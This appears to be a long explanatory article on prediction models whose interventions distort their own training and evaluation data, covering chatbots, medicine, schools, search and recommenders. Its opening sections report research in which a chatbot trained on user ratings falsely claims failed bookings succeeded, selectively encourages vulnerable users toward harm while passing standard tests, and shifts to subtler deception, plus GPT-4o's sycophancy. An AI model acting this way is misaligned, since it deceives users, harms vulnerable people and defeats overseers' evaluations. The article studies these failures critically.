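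In one test, the chatbot's booking tool failed. Simulated users could not see the tool's output, and they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded. A thumbs-up here poorly predicts even the same user's later opinion, since the user will eventually discover that there is no ticket.

Another test involved conversations like therapy sessions, in which users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Only some users were "gameable", meaning that they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

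The average rating hides this behaviour because it combines most users' approval of sound advice with approval from the gameable 2%, who like their advice because it is unsound. The ratings from the 2% also do not show how other users would react to the same encouragement, because other users never receive it. Similarly, the app that notifies everyone with an abandoned basket and nobody else has no comparison group in its records.

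Tests that don't include gameable users can also fail to reveal the problem. After training with 2% gameable users, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour, with mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on harmful replies in the therapy test, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking test, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, which would be harder to detect.

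The experiment used only simulated raters, which the researchers acknowledge were sometimes unrealistic. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. This assumption is modest, but it leaves open how large that minority is and whether a company's other training signals would outweigh the minority's ratings.

### What happened with GPT-4o

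In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user ratings can favour more agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

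OpenAI's new model generally did well in offline tests, though none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy specifically. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

Random assignment makes an A/B test a fair comparison of how people respond to two models, but it does not make their approval a good measure of the replies' quality. If flattery raises ratings, a randomised test will correctly find that the flattering model gets higher ratings. The participants may have been typical of ChatGPT's users, so the failure need not have come from testing the wrong people. OpenAI treated the ratings as evidence of quality, although they came from people whom the replies had just influenced.

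The episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI also presents its explanation as an early assessment. The episode does confirm that a model on a real service can do well in offline tests and an A/B test and still behave badly enough for the company to withdraw it. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy as part of its release process and may block a release over poor behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

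### Ratings of real conversations

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to look for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. For example, some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word.

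Conversations with severe disempowerment potential were rare. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe kind, which could seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

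This fits the concern that people reward replies that do not serve them well, and some users later expressed regret about messages Claude had drafted. But the study is observational, so it cannot show that the replies caused the higher ratings. People who look to a chatbot for reassurance may rate it more generously. A rating also applies to a whole conversation, so it does not identify which reply the user liked.

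Users choose whether to rate conversations, so those who do may differ from those who don't. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, and Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. The model may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings. They note that a new model can change who uses the chatbot and who rates it. The next model would then learn from a different group of people as well as different replies.

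Developers often train a preference model on human judgements and use its scores in place of new ratings, but this does not necessarily solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues used artificial prompts to test a preference model that had been trained, in Anthropic's style, to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes preferred the reply with more disempowerment potential. Such a model can apply the short-term preferences of the people who rated its training data to conversations with people who never rated anything.

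## Evidence from medicine, schools and search data

Hospitals and schools offer clearer cases than platforms, because doctors and teachers can usually explain whom they help and why. Deaths and graduations are also easier to interpret than clicks or ratings. In this section, the intervention is medical treatment, extra attention at school or a change to a search engine, and "unmanipulated" means without that intervention.

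### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including the one mentioned earlier, that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern in the records was real, because intensive care worked so well for patients with asthma that they died less often than other patients. The model had learned the risk for asthma patients who get intensive care, so it would underestimate the risk for any who were sent home because of its predictions.

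The 2015 paper uses records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. It measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor; random guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.858 on 4,352 held-out patients, but it too treated asthma as lowering the risk of death. The test could not expose this error because hospitals had treated the held-out patients the same way as the patients in the training data.

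This model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so doctors can inspect the contributions and delete or redraw any that look wrong. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. The original project had rejected its neural networks because nobody could check what else they had learned, even though they reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

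Deleting asthma's contribution means the model ignores asthma, which the doctors considered a serious danger. To find the right value, the researchers would need outcomes for asthma patients who did not get intensive care. Editing also depends on someone noticing the problem, and nothing would have looked odd if treatment had reduced a high risk only to an average one.

The explanation rests on the doctors' judgement. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, another account of the project, reports that they thought most asthma patients "probably" went straight to hospital or intensive care, and that these patients probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier. If early arrival explains some of the lower risk, that part does not come from intensive care and might also apply to asthma patients sent home. The size of the model's error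 for those patients is therefore unknown.

### Prognoses that fulfil themselves

A model's predictions can also lead doctors to withhold a treatment that works. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and keeps radiotherapy for the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it helps.

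Suppose 50 of 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Among the other 50, who have fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
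| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Expected squared error | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Ten more patients die, yet the model scores better on both measures. With a single yes-or-no feature, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that occurred among patients with fast-growing ones. Both shares start at 60%, and the new policy raises them to 75% and 67% by widening the gap in survival between the two groups.

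The formal result covers a model with one yes-or-no feature, which splits patients into two groups, and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. The hospital now treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. If treatment doesn't lower the probability of the outcome in either group, the AUC cannot fall when the hospital adopts the rule. If treatment lowers it in both groups, the AUC must fall. Both results hold however accurate the model was beforehand. The outcome can be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack, so a rising AUC can accompany either benefit or harm.

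Checking calibration would expose the problem in the example, because the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. But a model retrained on the hospital's new records would predict 20% and appear correct, even though that prediction would be 20 points too low for the same patients if they got radiotherapy.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after the hospital adopts it, any changes in treatment did not affect the outcome it predicts. Their conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions goes too far. If the hospital had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival and the model's calibration would have stayed the same, but 50 patients would have avoided the side effects.

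The paper contains proofs and simulations but no patient data. In some of the harmful simulated cases, the AUC rose by more than 0.1, even though the treatment was beneficial on average. Doctors do use prognoses to guide treatment. For example, the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer is a tool for avoiding overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook. The paper does not address how often such scores cause harm.

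Withholding treatment also removes the evidence that would show when a prediction is out of date. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. If this threshold excludes everyone who has had a stem-cell transplant, the hospital will not notice when better ECMO technology could save some of them.

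*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a prediction of a poor outcome. These patients are a fair guide to how similar untreated patients would have fared only if doctors did not choose them for reasons missing from the records.

### Alerts that staff act on

When staff give extra help to the patients a model flags, a useful model can appear to get worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without help, and an alert system flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. Its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it flags, is 80%, and 53% of its alerts are correct. If staff prevent half of the 80 flagged cases, 60 patients still deteriorate, including 40 the system flagged. Measured sensitivity falls to 67%, and only 27% of the alerts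 look correct. If staff prevented all 80 cases, every alert would look false.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* demonstrates this with a published model based on hospital records. The researchers took patients whom the model had flagged but doctors had not treated, relabelled some of them as treated, and changed some of their bad outcomes to good ones. The AUC dropped significantly as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model stayed the same. A hospital that blamed the model for the lower score might abandon a good model. If it retrained the model on the new outcomes, it would repeat the error of the pneumonia model.

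Evidence from hospitals that use such models is harder to interpret. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* reviews models that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About two thirds of the studies done after deployment did not report how accurate the model was in use. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two reported marked declines. Successful treatment could cause a decline, but so could other changes listed in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), such as those in patients, equipment and clinical practice. Alerts might even raise measured accuracy by prompting doctors to test for sepsis and record cases they would otherwise have missed.

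*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises two large studies. One followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals that used an alert system called TREWS. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 19%, among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. The study adjusted for differences between patients but did not randomise how quickly clinicians responded, so other differences may explain some of the gap.

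The other study tested a different, proprietary sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63 and a sensitivity of 33%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that successful treatment could contribute to a poor result like this one, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. In the example above, staff would have to prevent 70 of the 80 flagged cases to bring sensitivity down from 80% to 33%. If they prevented 19% of the flagged cases, sensitivity would fall only to 76%.

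### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used search activity to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Google's engineers fitted it to figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which usually arrive about two weeks late. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They exceeded the CDC's figures by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season and were more than double them in early 2013. Its average absolute error was 56% larger than that of a simple forecast based on older CDC data and seasonal patterns.

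One explanation for the errors in Google Flu Trends is that Google had changed what people searched for. In June 2011 it announced that its results would suggest further searches, and in February 2012 it announced that searches for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" would return possible diagnoses. These features could lead people to search for flu treatments, or for how to tell flu from a cold. Both kinds of search closely tracked the errors.

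Suppose 100 people with flu used to make 50 flu-related searches, and search suggestions raise this to 80. A model trained on the old behaviour would infer that 160 people have flu. It would still be right about people who search without suggestions.

This differs from the medical cases because Google's changes affected the features (searches) and not the outcome (doctor visits), so they are not manipulation in the sense defined at the beginning. They still produce the same kind of concept shift, because a given number of searches now corresponds to less illness. The order is also reversed, since Google fitted the model before these changes and then applied it to people whose searches the changes had influenced.

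Overfitting is another explanation. The developers had searched 50 million terms for those that best matched only 1,152 data points, so some terms probably matched by chance. They had to remove terms related to high school basketball, which, like flu, has a winter season. The original model also missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season, and Google updated the model that year. Overfitting would make the model unreliable, but it does not by itself explain why nearly all the later errors were in the same direction.

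Media coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu in the winter of 2012–13. But the overestimates had begun more than a year earlier, and the 2009 version of the model had still worked during earlier flu scares.

The long run of overestimates began two months after Google announced search suggestions, which fits the explanation based on those suggestions. But the evidence is circumstantial. Google never published the 45 search terms in the model, so outsiders had to guess at them using another Google tool. Google also made many other changes, reporting 86 in June and July 2012 alone. A comparison with randomly chosen users who saw no suggestions would have been far more informative.

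### Early warnings in Wisconsin schools

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which predicted whether pupils would finish high school on time. It labelled about 11% of them high risk and 6% moderate risk, and advised schools to attend to the high-risk group first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied about 215,000 pupils with eighth-grade predictions and known outcomes. About 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

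If schools helped the pupils labelled high risk, the label should have made graduation more likely. The researchers tested this with a regression discontinuity design, comparing 1,888 pupils whose scores fell just above or just below the cutoff for the label. They estimated that being labelled high risk instead of moderate risk raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), so the data are compatible with no effect or a substantial one. When they included pupils up to twice as far from the cutoff, the estimate fell to 2.4 points.

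They also checked whether adding the system's predictions to the pupils' other features helped a new model predict graduation. The AUC was 0.863 with the predictions and 0.862 without them. This is weak evidence that the predictions had no effect, because pupils with the same features got different predictions only when the yearly retraining changed the model.

A limited effect would not be surprising. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received. About two thirds of districts regularly logged in to see them. Much of the risk also depended on circumstances a counsellor cannot change, since five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

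The study estimated the label's effect only near the cutoff, but suppose the label raises graduation by 4.8 points for everyone in the high-risk group. A model trained on these pupils would then be 4.8 points too optimistic about similar pupils without the label, such as those who came after the system ended. Across all pupils, this would add 0.11 × 0.048², or about 0.0003, to the expected squared error. That is an increase of about half of one per cent over the new models' squared error of 0.052. Even an effect of 11.6 points would add only about 3%.

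The original system had larger problems. Its AUC was 0.80 in use, below the 0.86 estimated in earlier work, and its predicted chances of graduating were far too low. About 80% of White pupils with a score of about 35% graduated, as did about 80% of non-White pupils with a score of about 60%. Successful help for high-risk pupils would make the scores look too low, but gaps of 45 and 20 points are much larger than any plausible effect of the label. The system still ranked pupils well enough to identify a group at much higher risk than the rest.

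### Why the cases differ, and why platforms are harder to study

The error from training on treated people depends on what share of similar people were treated and how much the treatment affected them. How much this error reduces the model's overall accuracy also depends on how many people it affects.

| Case | Who was affected | Size of the effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Most asthma patients, according to doctors | Unknown, but apparently enough to make a dangerous condition look protective | Patient records and doctors' explanation |
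| Radiotherapy | Everyone before the new policy | 20 points for fast-growing tumours in the worked example | Proof and simulations |
| TREWS alerts | Sepsis patients with a quickly confirmed alert | 3.3 points lower mortality | Observational study |
| Google Flu Trends | Potentially anyone using the search engine | Unknown; total overestimates exceeded 50% in one season | Timing and search patterns |
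| Wisconsin schools | 11% of pupils | 4.8 points, with an interval that includes zero | Comparison around a cutoff |

The low overall share of labelled pupils in Wisconsin only partly explains why the model's accuracy would hold up. Every pupil with a score below the cutoff got the label, just as nearly all the asthma patients may have gone to intensive care. But a label on a counsellor's screen may have no effect on the pupil, whereas intensive care can save a patient's life.

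Direct evidence from commercial platforms is scarcer, partly because outsiders rarely have an independent record of the outcome. The errors in Google Flu Trends came to light because the CDC counted doctor visits independently of what people typed into Google. Clicks usually appear only in the platform's own logs, and the company decides who may study them. The intervention is also harder to isolate, because platforms change often and may simultaneously influence the same user through rankings, prices and notifications.

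Even when companies run experiments, they usually want to know whether an intervention works. The loyalty-programme experiment, for instance, measured how much push messages raised spending. To measure the prediction error as well, researchers would have to train a model on the shoppers who got messages and test it on those who did not.

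## How to measure accuracy on unmanipulated users

A platform can measure a model's accuracy on unmanipulated users by withholding the intervention from some people at random and comparing what they do with what the model predicted. With squared error, the quantity to estimate is

E[(y − f̂(x))² | do(B = 0)]

averaged over the kinds of users the model will serve. The do-operator rules out a tempting shortcut, which is to score the model on whoever happened to receive no notification. If an app notifies the tenth of its users with the highest purchase probabilities, everyone left over is someone it considered less likely to buy. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, warn against the same shortcut in medicine. Patients who received a risk score but no treatment cannot stand in for patients without a score, because doctors usually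 have reasons for leaving someone untreated.

### A random holdout group

The app should choose its holdout group at random before it decides whom to notify. It then makes predictions for these users as usual, sends them no notifications during the week, and records what they buy.

Suppose the model predicts an average purchase rate of 30% for 1,000 held-out users, and 200 of them (20%) buy something. The standard error of the observed rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

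Smaller gaps require larger groups. Developers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of users they need is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the purchase rate and d is the gap. For a rate of 20% and a gap of one point, n is about 12,500. An average can also hide errors that cancel out, such as predictions that are too high for new users and too low for regular ones. To detect a one-point gap in each of these groups, the app would need about 12,500 held-out users in each.

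A gap in the holdout group can have causes other than notifications, so developers should also check the predictions for notified users in the same week. If 30% of those users buy, as predicted, the notifications are the likely cause. If only 20% buy, the gap probably has another cause, such as a fall in demand since the model was trained.

A low error can also be misleading, because a model trained on unmanipulated behaviour might do much better. Developers can find out how much of the error is avoidable by training a second model on half of the holdout group and comparing the two models on the other half.

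### How many people to hold out

If a notification raises the purchase rate by 6 percentage points, withholding it from a holdout group of 12,500 users means about 750 fewer purchases for the app.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues study the trade-off for medical risk scores, where the holdout group also supplies the training data for the next version of the score. If n of N people go without a score, the total cost is

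k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost for someone without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for someone whose score comes from a model trained on n held-out people. A larger holdout group leaves more people without a score but gives everyone else a more accurate one.

Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that the best holdout group has 10,271 people, or 2.6% of the total (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438). A second method gave a size of 13,313 and almost the same expected number of cases. Both estimates rely on synthetic data for how quickly the score improves with more training examples, so they illustrate the method and are not a recommendation for hospitals.

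If the score's squared error is proportional to 1/n, where n is the size of the holdout group, the best n grows with the square root of N, the total number of users. A service with four times as many users therefore needs a holdout group only twice as large. When the best size is uncertain, a group that is slightly too large is usually safer than one that is slightly too small.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that without a holdout group, everyone eventually gets inaccurate scores. This is their reply to the concern that withholding a useful score may be unfair to the people in that group. They accept that the argument fails where it would be unacceptable for even one person to go without a score.

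### What spoils a holdout group

Habits can outlast the notifications that created them, so the cleanest holdout group is a random share of new users, chosen when they join and never sent those notifications.

Held-out users may also have friends who receive notifications and pass on the offers. Suppose 17% of the holdout group would buy if nobody received notifications, and messages from friends raise this to 20%. A model that predicts 30% then looks 10 points too high, but it would be 13 points too high if the shop sent no notifications.

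The app can reduce this influence by holding out whole towns or groups of friends. Such a test needs more people, because members of a group tend to behave alike. With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.02 between members' purchases, the test needs about 25,000 people instead of 12,500.

In hospitals, doctors who see scores for some patients may learn which features the model associates with high risk and apply that knowledge to patients without scores. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning different doctors to the two groups.

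Other interventions can also change in response to the holdout. *Barriers for Academic Data Science Research* (Greene, Martens and Shmueli) discusses a dating-site experiment which found that anonymous browsing reduced people's matches because it hid their visits to other users' profiles. If the site's recommender still used those hidden visits, it might have recommended the anonymous browsers to the people whose profiles they had visited, weakening the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

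Similarly, a shopping app might have a system that emails inactive customers to win them back. When held-out users stop getting notifications and visit less, the system sends them more emails, which affect their purchases. To prevent this, the app has to email both groups on the same schedule. That can be difficult even for people who work at the company. Greene and colleagues quote YouTube's data scientists, who wrote that their system contained multiple agents, "many of which we do not have control over".

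### Whether a customer's A/B test can detect manipulation

Shmueli and Tafti argue that a business customer's own A/B tests are unlikely to reveal that a platform is pushing users towards its predictions. Random assignment puts about the same share of manipulated users in both arms, so the manipulation's effect cancels out when the customer compares the averages.

Suppose the insurer from their scenario tests a safety message on a random half of a group of drivers. Without manipulation, the message would reduce average app use from 30 to 26. If the platform's notifications add 5 uses for every driver, the averages become 35 without the message and 31 with it. The difference is still 4, so the insurer correctly measures the effect of its message but can't tell from the test that the notifications increased app use.

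This cancellation is exact only if the manipulation has the same average effect in both arms. It fails if the platform moves each driver's behaviour towards a prediction made before the test. At λ = 0.5, the platform removes half of every departure from the prediction, including the part caused by the safety message, so the difference between the arms shrinks from 4 to 2. Shmueli and Tafti's argument that the manipulation leaves the comparison unaffected does not apply here, but their conclusion still holds. The insurer would probably blame a weak message rather than interference by the platform.

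A different A/B test can detect the manipulation. The platform makes predictions for all the drivers, then switches the manipulation off for a random half of them. In the earlier example, the expected squared error would be 25 in the manipulated arm and 100 in the other. A few dozen drivers in each arm would probably be enough to detect a gap that large. The insurer should compare errors and not just average behaviour, because steering can make predictions look much more accurate without changing the average.

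A dishonest platform could leave the manipulation on in both arms, so the test would show no difference. The insurer can make this harder by hiding which drivers it will check. For example, it could collect predictions for 100,000 drivers and choose 1,000 at random after the week is over. If the platform had manipulated only 1,000 drivers, about 10 of them would be in the insurer's sample. The platform would have to manipulate most of the 100,000 to fake a good score. If the insurer also knows which drivers were in the original demonstration, it can compare the error on those drivers with the error on the new sample.

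### Showing items at random

Some platforms and researchers have shown people items chosen at random instead of turning off recommendations, which would leave users with an empty page. The table compares the four datasets that researchers commonly use.

| Dataset | Ordinary records | Records for testing | How researchers obtained the test records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 (songs) | 311,704 | 54,000 | 5,400 users each rated 10 random songs |
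| Coat (clothes shopping) | 6,960 | 4,640 | 290 paid participants each rated 16 random coats |
| KuaiRec (short videos) | 1,325,197 | 270,180 | A subset of users gave feedback on nearly every video in a fixed set |
| KuaiRand-Pure (short videos) | 1,436,609 | 1,186,059 | The app inserted random videos into ordinary feeds |

*PUID* (2026), a method for correcting recommendation data, treats KuaiRec's test records as the result of random exposure. But *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes KuaiRec as a fully observed dataset and warns that it is inevitably biased towards popular items.

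KuaiRand comes closest to a holdout on a live platform. For about two weeks in 2022, the Chinese video app Kuaishou sometimes replaced one recommended video in a user's list with a random video from a pool of 7,583. Users did not know about the replacements, so they reacted as they normally would. In Yahoo! R3 and Coat, people rated items because researchers asked them to.

*When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used KuaiRand to compare how the same 12,472 users watched the same 5,486 videos when the ordinary feed chose them and when they were inserted at random. On average, people watched 34% of a video chosen by the feed and 13% of one inserted at random. A model that had learned only the average from the ordinary feed would therefore overestimate viewing of randomly inserted videos by a factor of about 2.5.

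The feed had much less effect on the order of the 38 video categories. The rank correlation between the two sets of category averages was 0.78, and seven of the ten most-watched categories were the same. The difference in viewing is not purely the feed's effect on any one person, because users did not necessarily see the same video both ways and the ordinary feed tends to choose videos that suit each user.

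Zhang and colleagues then used the random videos to correct the averages. They measured the gap for each category from 22 to 30 April and applied the same corrections to ordinary records from 1 to 8 May. This reduced the average error from 18.5 percentage points to 2.5. Applying a single correction to every category reduced it to 5.3. A platform could therefore keep its estimates up to date by continuing to make a small number of random recommendations, although this test covered only one app and one later week.

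### Weighting records by their chance of being seen

People watch less of what they are shown when recommendations are random. Inverse propensity weighting is meant to avoid this by getting the same information from ordinary records, weighting each observation in inverse proportion to its chance of being seen.

Suppose there are 200 possible pairings of a user and a film. The user would give the film five stars in 100 of them and one star in the other 100. The app predicts tastes well, so it shows users 50% of the films they would like and 5% of those they would dislike. Users rate everything they see, which produces 50 five-star ratings and 5 one-star ratings.

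One model predicts five stars for every pairing. Another predicts four stars for the films users like and two for those they dislike.

| Model | Average error on the ratings seen | Average error on all 200 pairings | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 5 | 0.36 | 2 | 2 |
| Predicts 4 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary average makes the worse model look better. To correct it, we count each five-star rating twice (1/0.5) and each one-star rating 20 times (1/0.05). For the model that always predicts five stars, the weighted errors add up to 5 × 20 × 4 = 400. Dividing by the 200 pairings gives the true average error of 2.

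The correction is right on average but can be unstable. If the app had happened to show only three disliked films, the estimate would have been 1.2. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of pairings. It would have given 1.5, but it is slightly biased.

The same idea works for notifications. If an app notifies a random 80% of basket users and a random 20% of everyone else, basket users are underrepresented among those who aren't notified. Among these users, giving basket users a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1.25 restores the original mix. Reweighting failed earlier because it used a mixture of manipulated and unmanipulated outcomes, but here it uses only users who received no notification.

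### Results of weighting

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) gave an influential early demonstration of weighting in *Recommendations as Treatments*. They filled in the missing ratings in a MovieLens dataset so that they knew every true value, then revealed about 5% of the ratings, mostly high ones. One set of predictions gave five stars to some one-star films, and another gave five stars to some four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026, but the ordinary test gave 0.011 and 0.173, so the less accurate set appeared more accurate. The weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

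They also used the weights to train models, which they tested on randomly chosen items. On Yahoo! R3, weighting reduced the squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. On Coat, the improvement was smaller, from 1.202 to 1.093. Schnabel and colleagues estimated the Yahoo! weights using 5% of the random ratings, so that result required random data for more than testing.

Newer work still relies on random records. *ConAlign* (2026) trains on 70% of the ordinary records and half of the random ones in Yahoo! R3 and Coat. Many other methods have no random records for estimating the chance of exposure. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Islam, Faruk and colleagues, 2026) explains that weighting methods often use an item's popularity instead. Popularity is a crude measure of exposure, since a song may be popular because the platform promoted it or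 because people like it.

Weighting can be imprecise even when the probabilities are known. Zhang and colleagues simulated a platform that rarely showed some combinations of users and videos. The weighted data were only as informative as an equally weighted sample about 5% of the size. Weighting with the correct probabilities gave an average error of 0.052 in the relative levels of the categories, compared with 0.021 for subtracting each user's average, even though the second method is biased. With five times as many records per user, the error from weighting fell by about half.

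### When weighting gives the wrong answer

Weighting cannot recover outcomes that the platform never allowed to happen. If the film app had shown none of the films users dislike, there would be no one-star ratings to weight more heavily, and the model that always predicts five stars would appear perfect. Random insertion has the same limit for videos outside the pool it draws from. Kuaishou's 7,583 randomly inserted videos are a tiny fraction of the 32 million in the largest version of KuaiRand.

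Hidden causes of exposure are harder to notice. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) studies a recommender that uses information missing from its log. To put numbers on its example, suppose a music app has 1,000 users. 400 love jazz and always click on a jazz playlist, and the other 600 never do. The app can usually tell which users love jazz, and it shows the playlist to 360 of them and 60 of the others.

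The log records only that 420 of the 1,000 users saw the playlist and 360 of them clicked. A researcher who gives every record a weight of 1/0.42 will conclude that 86% of all users would click on it, but the correct figure is 40%. The researcher would therefore prefer this playlist to a pop playlist that 70% would click on.

A common check is whether the weights average 1 across all records, with a weight of 0 for each record where the user did not see the playlist. Here they do, because 0.42 × 1/0.42 = 1. Jeunen and London prove that this check always passes when researchers estimate the probabilities from the same incomplete log. If the log had included each user's real chance of seeing the playlist, the researcher could have weighted the 360 clicks by 1/0.9 and got the correct 40%.

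Weighting also cannot undo a change in tastes. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (Zhu, Ma and Li, 2023) describes the standard approach, which compares showing someone an item to giving a patient a treatment. This approach defines a user's rating of an item by whether the user saw that item, and leaves out everything the user saw before. Random insertion has the same problem with established users, because their tastes may already reflect the ordinary feed.

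### What a platform should record and disclose

A platform usually cannot reconstruct its reasons for an intervention months later, so it should record them at the time. For each decision about a user, a useful log contains:

- the features, the prediction and the version of the model;
- whether the platform intervened, and how;
- the probability it gave to intervening, including when it did not intervene;
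- whether the user was in a holdout group, and since when;
- which other interventions were running.

Kuaishou keeps the probability of a random insertion secret for commercial reasons, and the public KuaiRand data do not include a video's position in the list or which video it replaced. Researchers therefore cannot tell how much position contributed to the difference in viewing.

Greene and colleagues recommend that platforms tell researchers the purpose of an intervention, whom it affects, what kinds of algorithm it uses and how it connects to other systems, such as those that make predictions. They consider access to the source code less useful. A buyer or auditor should also ask for the model's error on the holdout group, the group's size, how long its members had gone without the intervention, and separate results for important groups of users. A platform without a holdout group can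 still disclose that it has none.

### What outsiders can obtain

Independent researchers have lost some of their main sources of platform data. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Even with these sources, researchers might not have been able to tell which users received which intervention.

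Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, to give researchers access to data. About 25 services qualify, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list in August 2026.

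This access is for research on "systemic risks", such as harm to children or to elections, so researchers would have to explain how a prediction error contributes to one. The law also does not define "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms take advantage of this by offering only aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Aggregated data could still be enough to check calibration, because a platform could publish average predictions and outcomes for held-out and other users at each level of predicted risk without releasing individual records. But if the platform has never withheld the intervention at random, researchers can't make this comparison even with full access to its data.

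Large platforms must also publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe these documents as long, legalistic and often hard to understand. The documents cover topics such as illegal content, child safety and freedom of expression, so they may not include a model's error on a holdout group.

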